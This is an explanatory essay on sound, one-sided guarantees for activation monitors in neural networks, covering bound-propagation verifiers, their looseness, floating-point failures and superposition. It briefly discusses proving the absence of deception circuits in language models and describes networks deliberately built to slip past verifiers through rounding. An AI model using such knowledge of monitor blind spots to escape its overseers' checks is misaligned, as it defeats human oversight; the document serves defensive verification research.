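# One-sided guarantees about the internal states of neural networks

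## What a one-sided guarantee says

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through intermediate calculations. These calculations often contain information that the output does not reveal, and researchers have built checks for it, including checks for whether a language model is processing a request about weapons. A check can mistakenly report something that is absent or miss something that is present. A one-sided guarantee rules out one of these errors but not the other. In the form that matters most for safety, the answer "absent" is certain to be correct within stated limits, but the answer "present" may be wrong.

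Software engineers have long used guarantees of this form on ordinary programs. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) gives the example of the Astrée analyser, which automatically proves that millions of lines of safety-critical C code are free of runtime errors. The drawback of the method is that it may also warn about code that is fine. What the analyser should check is less obvious with a neural network, because nobody wrote or named the intermediate steps.

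### Layers, activations and features

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph of simple operations. A very small network takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, so the whole network is the function max(0, 2x + 1). Real networks run many such operations side by side and stack them in *layers*, each working on the numbers from the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are the *hidden layers*. The list of numbers that a hidden layer computes for a given input is an *activation* (or hidden state). An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and in large language models d is in the thousands.

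Anyone with access to the network can read an activation exactly, but it is hard to know what the activation represents. A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, for example that a film review is favourable. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If v is a vector of length 1 in this direction and h is an activation, the *reading* is the projection r = v · h, a single number that is high when the activation lies far along the direction. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold.

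How well this works can depend on how the feature is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones in the model's hidden states with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers trained the probes to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Other features don't fit a single direction. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that all features are linear directions "almost certainly false" for current language models, though it accepts that directions approximate some features well. A layer of d neurons may also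 store many more than d features, which is called superposition and is examined in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only relative to a particular model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A guarantee should be equally specific about its *scope*, which is the set of inputs, the model and the conditions it covers. Even a rigorous proof guarantees nothing outside that scope.

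A *monitor* is a check that runs on each input while the network is in use and either clears the input or raises an alarm. Probes need so little computation that they can serve as monitors. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

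### Three verdicts on one reading

For a single input there is no need to estimate a reading, since one can run the network and compute it. The problem changes when the question concerns a whole set of inputs, perhaps an infinite one. Suppose that some method (interval and linear bounds are the usual ones) has established that every input in the set gives a reading between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Suppose also that the feature counts as active when the reading is at least t. Three verdicts are then possible:

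- If u < t, the feature is ruled out. Every reading is at most u, so none can reach t.
- If l ≥ t, the feature is confirmed. Every reading is at least l, so all of them reach t.
- If l < t ≤ u, the answer is unknown.

With t = 1, bounds of −0.3 and 0.8 show that the feature is absent for the entire set, bounds of 1.2 and 2.0 show that it is present for the entire set, and bounds of 0.4 and 1.6 show neither.

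The interval from l to u is an *over-approximation* of the readings, meaning that it contains every value that can occur and possibly others that cannot. The third verdict, "unknown", exists because of these possible extra values. For example, the true readings might run from 0.2 to 0.9 while the method gives bounds of −0.4 and 1.3. The verdict is then "unknown" even though the feature is not active on any input in the set. *Soundness and Completeness in Neural Network Verification*, a guide to the field, warns against taking "unknown" to mean "unsafe", since a tighter method or a smaller set of inputs may settle the question. If the bounds are a distance w apart, the verdict can be "unknown" only when every reading in the set is within w of the threshold, because the readings and the threshold all lie in the same interval.

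A monitor can only raise an alarm or clear a case, so its designer must decide how to treat unknowns. If the feature is dangerous, the cautious choice is to treat them as alarms and clear a case only when u < t. This check is *sound*, meaning that within its scope it never clears a case where the property is present. It is also *imprecise*, meaning that it raises an alarm or returns "unknown" in some cases where the property is absent. Loose bounds make the check less precise, but it remains sound as long as the bounds contain every reading.

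Two kinds of error are possible in general. A *false alarm* is an alarm in a case where the property is absent, and a *miss* is a case with the property that the check clears. Imagine 1,000 cases, of which 10 have the property, and a sound check with the following results:

| | Alarm | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | 10 | 0 (misses) |
| Property absent | 198 (false alarms) | 792 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases with the property that the check flags, here 10 out of 10. A sound check has full coverage within its scope by definition. The *clearance rate* is the share of cases without the property that the check clears, here 792 out of 990, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the remaining 20%. When a property is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Here, only 10 of the 208 alarms are real, which is less than 5%. Rarity also makes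 overall accuracy misleading, since a check that cleared all 1,000 cases would be right 99% of the time with zero coverage.

Soundness alone is trivial to achieve. A check that always raises an alarm never misses anything, but its clearance rate is zero. In the example of the bounds, this means setting l to minus infinity and u to plus infinity. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer, compares such a check in Communications of the ACM to a bank that prevents fraud by rejecting every card payment. He thinks soundness should come first because missed errors do more damage than false alarms, but he adds that in practice "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop reading the warnings. A prospective user therefore learns rather little from a claim of soundness without a clearance rate.

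### The two directions of "sound"

The word "sound" causes confusion because different communities use it for opposite guarantees. Smaragdakis explains in *From Soundiness to Soundness* that an analysis is sound if its claims are true, but different analyses make different claims. A verifier's output is a claim that a program has no errors, so a sound verifier misses none, whereas a bug detector's output is a claim that a program has a particular error, so every warning from a sound one is real. He writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder", where "complete" means that the tool finds every bug.

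Logicians have built formal systems for each direction. *Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) compares the two best-known ones using a short program that requests memory and then writes to it. The request may fail, and the program then crashes. Hoare Logic, the classical system for proving programs correct, over-approximates the outcomes. A valid statement has to cover every possible outcome, so here it is "success or crash". That statement would still be valid if the crash could never happen, so it doesn't prove there is a bug. Incorrectness Logic under-approximates the outcomes. A valid statement may leave some out, but every outcome it includes has to be reachable. The statement "crash" is therefore enough to prove the bug, though it leaves open what else might go wrong. *Mizzle* (2026), which extends this second approach to programs with several simultaneous threads, credits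 the computer scientist Peter O'Hearn with observing that under-approximation is exactly what justifies a tool that reports only true bugs.

Whether a mistake makes an analysis unsound can depend on what the tool is used for. Meyer gives the example of an analyser that wrongly labels a piece of code as unreachable. If the tool advises programmers on style, the result is a superfluous warning. But if it is part of a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the compiler removes something the program needs, so the analysis is unsound.

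"False positive" is also ambiguous. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes soundness as "No False Positives". A positive there is a certificate, so a sound verifier never certifies a property that fails to hold. In *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*, a false positive is a spurious warning, and sound methods may produce many. From here on, "sound" has the verifier's meaning, so a clearance can be trusted but an alarm still needs investigation. "False alarm" and "miss" replace "false positive" and "false negative".

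### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees about activations also differ in what backs them. The strictest kind is a proof for every input in a set. Albarghouthi gives the example of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel. There are far too many to run through the network one at a time, but a method that computes bounds for the whole set at once can cover them all. A clearance then means that no image in the set has the property, including images that nobody has produced. The proof applies only to one network with fixed weights, and it does not cover an image that differs by 0.11 in even a single pixel. Proofs also often assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Albarghouthi notes research in which networks that had passed verification turned out to be potentially vulnerable once rounding was taken into account.

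Other proofs hold only under a condition, which the user checks at run time. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that works with conditions on the activations of a network's neurons. A solver, which is a program that either finds a solution to a set of constraints or shows that none exists, searches for an input that meets the condition but receives a different label from the expected one. If no such input exists, the condition guarantees the label. The proof takes a lot of computation but is done only once, in advance, and the user then only has to test each new input against the condition. Inputs that fail the test get no guarantee. If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool narrows the condition and tries again, if necessary until the condition covers only a single known input. The tool therefore always ends with a valid proof, but that proof may cover almost no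 inputs. The share of real inputs that meet the condition matters as much here as the clearance rate does for a monitor.

The third kind is statistical. It allows some misses but limits their rate, with a stated confidence, for inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration data. Suppose a developer finalizes a monitor, then tests it on 300 independently drawn cases that have the property, and it flags all of them. If the true miss rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The calculation needs no access to the network's internals and works for a model of any size, which explains much of its appeal. But the guarantee is not sound in the strict sense, and it depends on future cases resembling the 300. An adversary who writes inputs to evade the monitor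 breaks this assumption, whereas a proof over a set of inputs still covers the adversary's inputs if they are in that set.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

A single input that activates a feature shows that the feature can become active, but ruling this out requires accounting for every input in the scope. In 2025, Nanda applied this asymmetry to deception in advanced AI systems. He argued that researchers can find evidence for or against a hypothesis about a model, but that it seems extremely hard to prove rigorously that the model contains no circuit for deception (a circuit is a group of components that together carry out some function). A search could miss such a circuit, and it is unclear whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model before a negative result could settle the question. He was more optimistic about using such methods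 to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that a failure to show this would tell us little.

Nanda presented this as a tentative forecast of where research is heading, and he argued for combining imperfect safeguards rather than giving up. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December of that year his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work it could test on current models.

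Misses are much harder to find by testing than false alarms. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes this problem for Alive2, a program that checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve the meaning of code. False alarms are fairly easy to find because a tester can examine each alarm and see whether it was justified. A miss produces no alarm to examine, and provoking one takes a case that is known to be faulty, of which there are few. A developer who wants to measure a monitor's coverage on 300 genuine examples of a model deceiving its users faces the same shortage.

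One reply to Nanda is that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Nanda doubted that this would be safe, since researchers' reconstructions can carry more information than their labels suggest. Over-approximation, by contrast, works without a full understanding of the model because it allows for the worst that the unexplained part could contribute. If the upper bound still lies below the threshold, this proves the negative for that set of inputs. Less understanding means looser bounds and more unknowns, and for a large model the bounds may be too loose to prove any negatives.

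A proof of this sort covers only the reading, and whether the reading tracks the property has to be tested empirically. In the Othello model, for example, one could prove that the reading for "black piece" stays below its threshold on a whole set of games and still learn little about where the black pieces are, because the model represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

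## Bounding hidden activations over a set of inputs

Verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on a reading by starting from a description of the set of inputs and carrying it through the network layer by layer. Most of this research concerns *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input, such as slightly different pixel values, cannot change the label a network assigns. The methods also work for hidden features because a reading is a weighted sum of an activation's entries. A user can cut the network off at the relevant layer, make the weighted sum its new output and run the verifier on what is left. Some software doesn't require this modification. For example, the library auto_LiRPA derives bounds for any intermediate step of a network, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

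The methods differ in how they handle two operations. An *affine layer* computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, in symbols y = Wx + b. A *ReLU* replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A tiny network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the differences. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the reading be

r = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

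The reading is 0 for negative x, rises to its true maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. With a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8, the feature is absent on the whole set, so any alarm is false.

### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. To bound a weighted sum from above, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. To bound the sum from below, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

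In the example, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5], so the upper bound on r is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, twice the true maximum. No input reaches this bound, because ReLU(x) = 1 requires x = 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0 requires x ≤ 0.5. Each interval is exact for its own neuron, but the two intervals leave out the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

Affine layers alone can cause this loss. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, from which a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds y₁ and y₂ separately, each by [−2, 2], so it gives their sum the range [−4, 4]. The error grows with depth because each new interval's width is the sum of the old widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so positive and negative weights never cancel. To save memory,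 Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some intermediate steps of an otherwise tighter method. This shifted the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, and by 750 to 800 in one with six layers. The bounds stayed sound but were too loose to be useful. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies these methods to a communication system, also notes that interval bounds often become vacuous on deep networks.

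### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the lost information about how neurons depend on each other. It expresses each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input have the same unknown in their expressions. Zonotopes represent affine layers exactly because the weights of each unknown add up. In the example with two inputs, y₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and y₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, so their sum is 2ε₁, which has the correct range of [−2, 2].

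ReLUs are harder. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0, its output is always 0, so both cases can be handled exactly. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, meaning that the bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative. The verifier DeepZ then replaces the ReLU with a line of slope s = u/(u − l) and a new unknown ε for the error. For v between l and u, ReLU(v) − sv lies between 0 and −ul/(u − l), so the output is sv + m + mε, where m is half of that maximum.

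With x = ε₁, the rule gives

- ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃
- r = 0.125 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.375ε₃

The unknown ε₁ cancels, and the upper bound on r is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.75. This is better than 1 but still too high, because the method lets the two error terms vary independently although x determines them both. The method also requires more computation, because every unstable neuron adds an unknown to the calculations for all later layers.

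### Linear bounds with fixed or optimised slopes

DeepPoly and CROWN enclose each neuron between two linear functions of the neurons before it. The two methods are mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). Affine layers are again exact. For an unstable ReLU, the bounds are

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier works backwards from the reading. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line, then does the same for the layer before, until only a linear function of the input remains. The maximum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to compute. Since everything ends up in terms of the same input, the method preserves dependencies between neurons across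 many layers. What it loses is the bend in each unstable ReLU.

In the example, ReLU(x) has a positive weight and gets the upper line (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x − 0.5) has a negative weight and gets a lower line, so

r ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2λ(x − 0.5).

The bound depends heavily on λ. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives 3. With λ = 0.25, x cancels out and the bound is 0.75. DeepPoly typically chooses 0 or 1 for each neuron by a simple rule, whereas its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, the same technique that trains networks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes intervals as the fastest and loosest of the three methods, α-CROWN as the slowest and tightest, and DeepPoly as in between.

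One can also keep both extreme lower lines, requiring ReLU(v) to be at least 0 and at least v. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. This *triangle relaxation* is the tightest convex region for a single ReLU with a single input, but using it in full means solving a linear program, which takes more computation. In the example, it also gives 0.75. The worst case is at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows ReLU(x) to be 0.75 although its true value is 0.5.

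### Splitting on neurons

The remaining error comes from not knowing whether each unstable neuron's input is positive or negative, so a verifier can consider the two cases separately. In the example, it splits on the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and r = 0. If x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) equals x exactly, and the triangle for the other ReLU gives

r ≤ x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5),

which is at most 0.5. The larger of the two results is 0.5, the true maximum. The upper bounds lead to these verdicts:

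| Method | Upper bound on r | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | false alarm | false alarm |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | false alarm | cleared |
| Triangle, or linear bound with the best slope | 0.75 | false alarm | cleared |
| Split on the sign of x, then triangle | 0.5 | cleared | cleared |

Splitting helps much less when followed only by interval bounds. For x between 0 and 1, intervals still give an upper bound of 1. Cutting the range of x into 21 equal pieces would bring the bound below 0.6, but an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and cutting each of their ranges into 21 pieces is infeasible. Verifiers for large inputs therefore usually split on neurons and combine the splits with linear bounds.

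This procedure, *branch and bound*, keeps splitting any case whose bound is too high. It is *complete*, meaning that it answers every such question given enough time. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown". Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024, builds the condition for each split directly into its linear bounds. This lets it process up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU), but n unstable neurons can still lead to 2ⁿ cases.

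### Why loose bounds are hard to avoid

No known verifier for ReLU networks is always sound, always reaches a definite answer and is always fast. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast one exists. Verification can still succeed on particular networks. *Reluplex* verified properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved, for example, that one network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Trying every combination of signs could have taken 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, but the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out fast methods that may answer "unknown",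 or determine how often they must do so.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove limits on the precision of interval analysis, one of the fast methods. They consider three points on a line and require each point's label to hold in every interval around it that stops short of the border with the next region. A network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but for any ReLU network that does, whatever its depth or shape, interval analysis fails to prove it for at least one such interval. For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even when there are gaps between the regions. If neighbouring points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and each label must hold up to a distance α from its point, interval analysis cannot prove this for 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). With α = 0.5, the limit applies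 from nine points.

But Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every error ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so that the interval bounds are off by at most ε. The precision of the bounds depends on both the function and how the network computes it. For example, suppose a function equals 0 for x below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. If x ranges from 0 to 2 and a network computes the function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), interval analysis gives the range [−1, 2]. If the network instead computes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), interval analysis gives [0, 1], which is exact. Ordinary training doesn't favour the second form, and Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting arbitrary networks into forms that suit interval analysis is NP-hard.

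Tighter relaxations also have limits. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method of the triangle type could produce. On image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs), these bounds barely narrowed the gap between what existing fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could disprove. The experiment covered only particular networks, and part of the gap may be due to weak attacks. Baader and colleagues later proved that, even for a function as simple as max(x, y), no finite ReLU network computes the function in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box of inputs. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives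 an upper bound of 1.5, because at x = y = 1 it allows the ReLU to output 0.5 instead of 0.

One way around this barrier is to account for the individual neurons that feed into a ReLU, since the triangle uses only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this to obtain a stronger relaxation, with a fast algorithm that beats the best possible triangle bounds in experiments. Other methods relax several ReLUs together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, found that these methods are still not complete for general networks, but become complete if one adds a polynomial number of specially designed neurons or divides the inputs into suitable pieces. Dividing the inputs is a form of splitting and can require a lot of computation for the same reason.

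All these results concern families of networks or requirements that must hold on every box, so they don't imply that a particular reading on a particular set of inputs will end in "unknown".

### Training networks that are easier to bound

A developer can change the network to make it easier to verify, instead of improving the verifier. *Certified training* does this by computing bounds during training and adding a penalty when they are too loose to prove the desired property. Mirman and colleagues report that without such training, verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

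Training networks to be certifiable reduces their accuracy. In 2021, according to Mirman and colleagues, the best certified network for CIFAR-10 classified 60.5% of the test images correctly and provably robustly, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly without any guarantee. These figures are five years old and not directly comparable, because only the first requires provable robustness, but Baader and colleagues also describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as severe. Oddly, training with crude interval bounds has tended to work better than training with tighter ones. Baader and colleagues point to earlier work that found tighter bounds much harder to optimise. They considered it an open question whether solving this problem would lead to better networks.

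Certified training is less suited to hidden features than to classification. A direction that represented a feature before retraining may represent something else afterwards, so the developer would have to identify the features and test the probes again. Retraining an existing large language model would also be very expensive, so someone who wants to monitor one usually has to take its weights as they are.

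### When the computer rounds

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of operations. For example, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together, and it can vary between runs.

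Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The researchers proved that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, using only the addition of a list of fixed numbers. For some lists, interval arithmetic that adds the numbers in one order gives an interval that excludes the result a computer produces by adding them in another order. This happens even if the verifier accounts correctly for its own rounding. Linear bounds of the DeepPoly and CROWN type reduce to interval arithmetic in this case, so they have the same problem, and the researchers proved the corresponding result for zonotopes. Sorting the numbers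 by size first doesn't always find the smallest possible result, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

They also tested eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on digit classifiers deliberately altered to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of additions. One of these networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and only 0.11% at another. All ten configurations missed the precision-dependent behaviour. Three networks depended on the order of additions: every configuration detected the easiest case, four detected the middle one and none detected the hardest. The researchers considered the four successes accidental, because these verifiers offer no guarantee for such cases. However, none of the hardware and software settings in the study triggered the hardest case.

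Ordinary networks seem to be much less affected. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied verifiers that rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. Murray searched for images whose robustness certificates were false because of rounding. He found some for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at certified distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none among the test images at the usual distances, 0.141 to 0.3. When he altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, he found false certificates at the usual distances for 0.25% of the certified images on MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. His search could have missed others. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern if the user doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights. With trusted weights, one might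 reasonably assume that rounding errors are small and unsystematic, but the guarantee then rests partly on that assumption.

### Repairing the guarantee

*Outward rounding* is the oldest remedy. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can never make an interval too narrow. Szász and colleagues confirm that the resulting interval contains the exact value. It also contains the value the deployed network computes if the computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier copies this order, the precision and the rounding rules. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, the interval is not guaranteed to contain the deployed network's value.

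A more direct approach is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes work that expresses the network as code, usually in C, and checks it with software verification tools. Common network file formats don't specify the calculation in enough detail for this. Scale is another obstacle. Murray cites a benchmark of this kind whose largest network has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of the benchmark's problems.

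Murray takes a different route and keeps the exact-arithmetic analysis but adds an allowance for rounding. An ordinary Lipschitz check certifies an image if the score of the winning label exceeds every other score by more than L × d. Murray's check requires a larger lead, to cover the most that rounding could change the scores for any input within that distance. He compared it with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors. The share of test images that each method both certified and classified correctly was as follows:

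| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The comparison between the two methods is not quite even, because GPUPoly had to certify a smaller set of changes and Murray deliberately undercounted GPUPoly's rounding errors at 32 bits. The drop from exact to 32-bit arithmetic is more informative. Neither method lost anything in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither could certify any images in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers commonly run large language models with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, so a strict guarantee that includes rounding looks especially difficult for those models. Murray's theory also assumes standard rounding rules and excludes some shortcuts used in specialised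 hardware.

A bug in the verifier can still make a sound method fail. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers that produce a proof which a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so there is less code to trust. A proof that no input violates a property has to cover every case, so the verifier Marabou records its splits and the reasoning for each case in a tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Producing proofs also requires switching off some features that make the verifier fast.

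Elboher and colleagues propose to shrink these proofs by merging neurons with similar bounds into a smaller network. The full argument then combines a proof about the small network with a proof that its possible outputs include those of the original. They presented this as work in progress and had not yet measured how much it saves.

An automatic solver can also check the bounding rules themselves. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) asked language models to propose DeepPoly-style rules for functions other than ReLU. The solver then either proved that a rule was sound for all possible bounds or returned a counterexample, which the language model used in its next attempt. An accepted rule is therefore sound even if the language model guessed it.

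Checking a proof doesn't solve the rounding problem, though. Murray lists Marabou among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, and a correct proof about the exact network may still be wrong about the deployed one. His own work has a different gap, because he checked the theory with a proof assistant but issues the certificates with separate Python code that nobody has formally verified.

### Bounds for language models

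Deciding which inputs a guarantee should cover is difficult for a language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and see its output would have to try them all in the worst case. Computing bounds avoids this enumeration but requires a set of inputs with a simple description. Researchers therefore often use the set of all small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens of one text. Most points in such a set don't correspond to any text, and a rewording of the original may well lie outside it.

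Memory also limits verification of large networks, because a verifier has to store both the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 gigabytes for the weights alone. By distributing the weights over two GPUs, they cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. With splitting, however, most of the memory went into the adjustable slopes for each neuron, which this technique doesn't distribute. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security measure, calls both interval and linear bounds infeasible for complex architectures because of the time and memory they need.

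More memory wouldn't make the bounds tight, either. Language models are transformers, whose attention heads take weighted averages of information from different tokens. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so rules for ReLUs are not enough. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) both develop bounds for this step. Ataei tested his method on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. His bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. He attributes this to the fact that CROWN bounds one operation at a time and adds up the worst cases, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. The bounds in the example with two ReLUs are loose for the same reason.

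These results are for single heads, but a reading in a late layer depends on many heads and other components in sequence. Any slack in one layer's bounds carries over to the next. Lipschitz constants accumulate in a similar way. If each of 12 layers could at most double a change, multiplying the constants would give a bound of 4,096 times the original change, even if no real input comes close to it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* calls this accumulation pessimistic and adds that forcing the constants to be small would prevent the sharp attention patterns that some algorithms need. Even so, Lipschitz-based methods scale better than most, and Murray cites recent work that applies them to models with billions of parameters.

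It is hard to tell how loose a bound is without knowing the true answer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which verifies the effects of removing a skill from a small model, therefore runs an attack as well as a verifier. The verifier finds a size of change up to which a claim is certain to hold, the attack finds a size at which the claim fails, and the true limit lies between them. On a small ReLU network, CROWN found the exact limit, but no exact method was available for the transformer. The same approach would work for readings. If the upper bound is 5 and the highest reading a search can find is 0.4, the true maximum lies between them, so the verdict for a threshold of 1 is "unknown".

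The practical way to get useful bounds from a large model is to compute them across only a few layers. A reading in the second layer depends on only two layers of calculation, so its bounds can be much tighter than those for the final output. One can also start in the middle of the network, with a small set of activations instead of a set of texts, and bound the activations in the next layer or two. The same technique can widen an envelope of recorded activations so that it covers small changes to the recorded inputs.

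## Ruling out a feature when features share directions

A low reading does not by itself show that a feature is absent. If all feature directions were at right angles, each reading would depend only on its own feature, but d dimensions have room for at most d such directions. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions stores them in *superposition*. Some of their directions overlap, so one active feature can raise or lower the reading of another.

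In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that features can share directions in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five feature values into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored two of them at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network kept all five and spaced their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, and a ReLU at the output removes some of the remaining errors. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how much these results carry over to real networks.

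### How much the other features can hide

Suppose a layer stores n features with directions w₁, …, wₙ, each of length 1, and on a given input the features have strengths f₁, …, fₙ. The activation is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ + e,

where e is the *residual*, the part of the activation that the features don't account for. The reading for the first feature is the projection of h on w₁:

r₁ = f₁ + f₂(w₁ · w₂) + … + fₙ(w₁ · wₙ) + w₁ · e.

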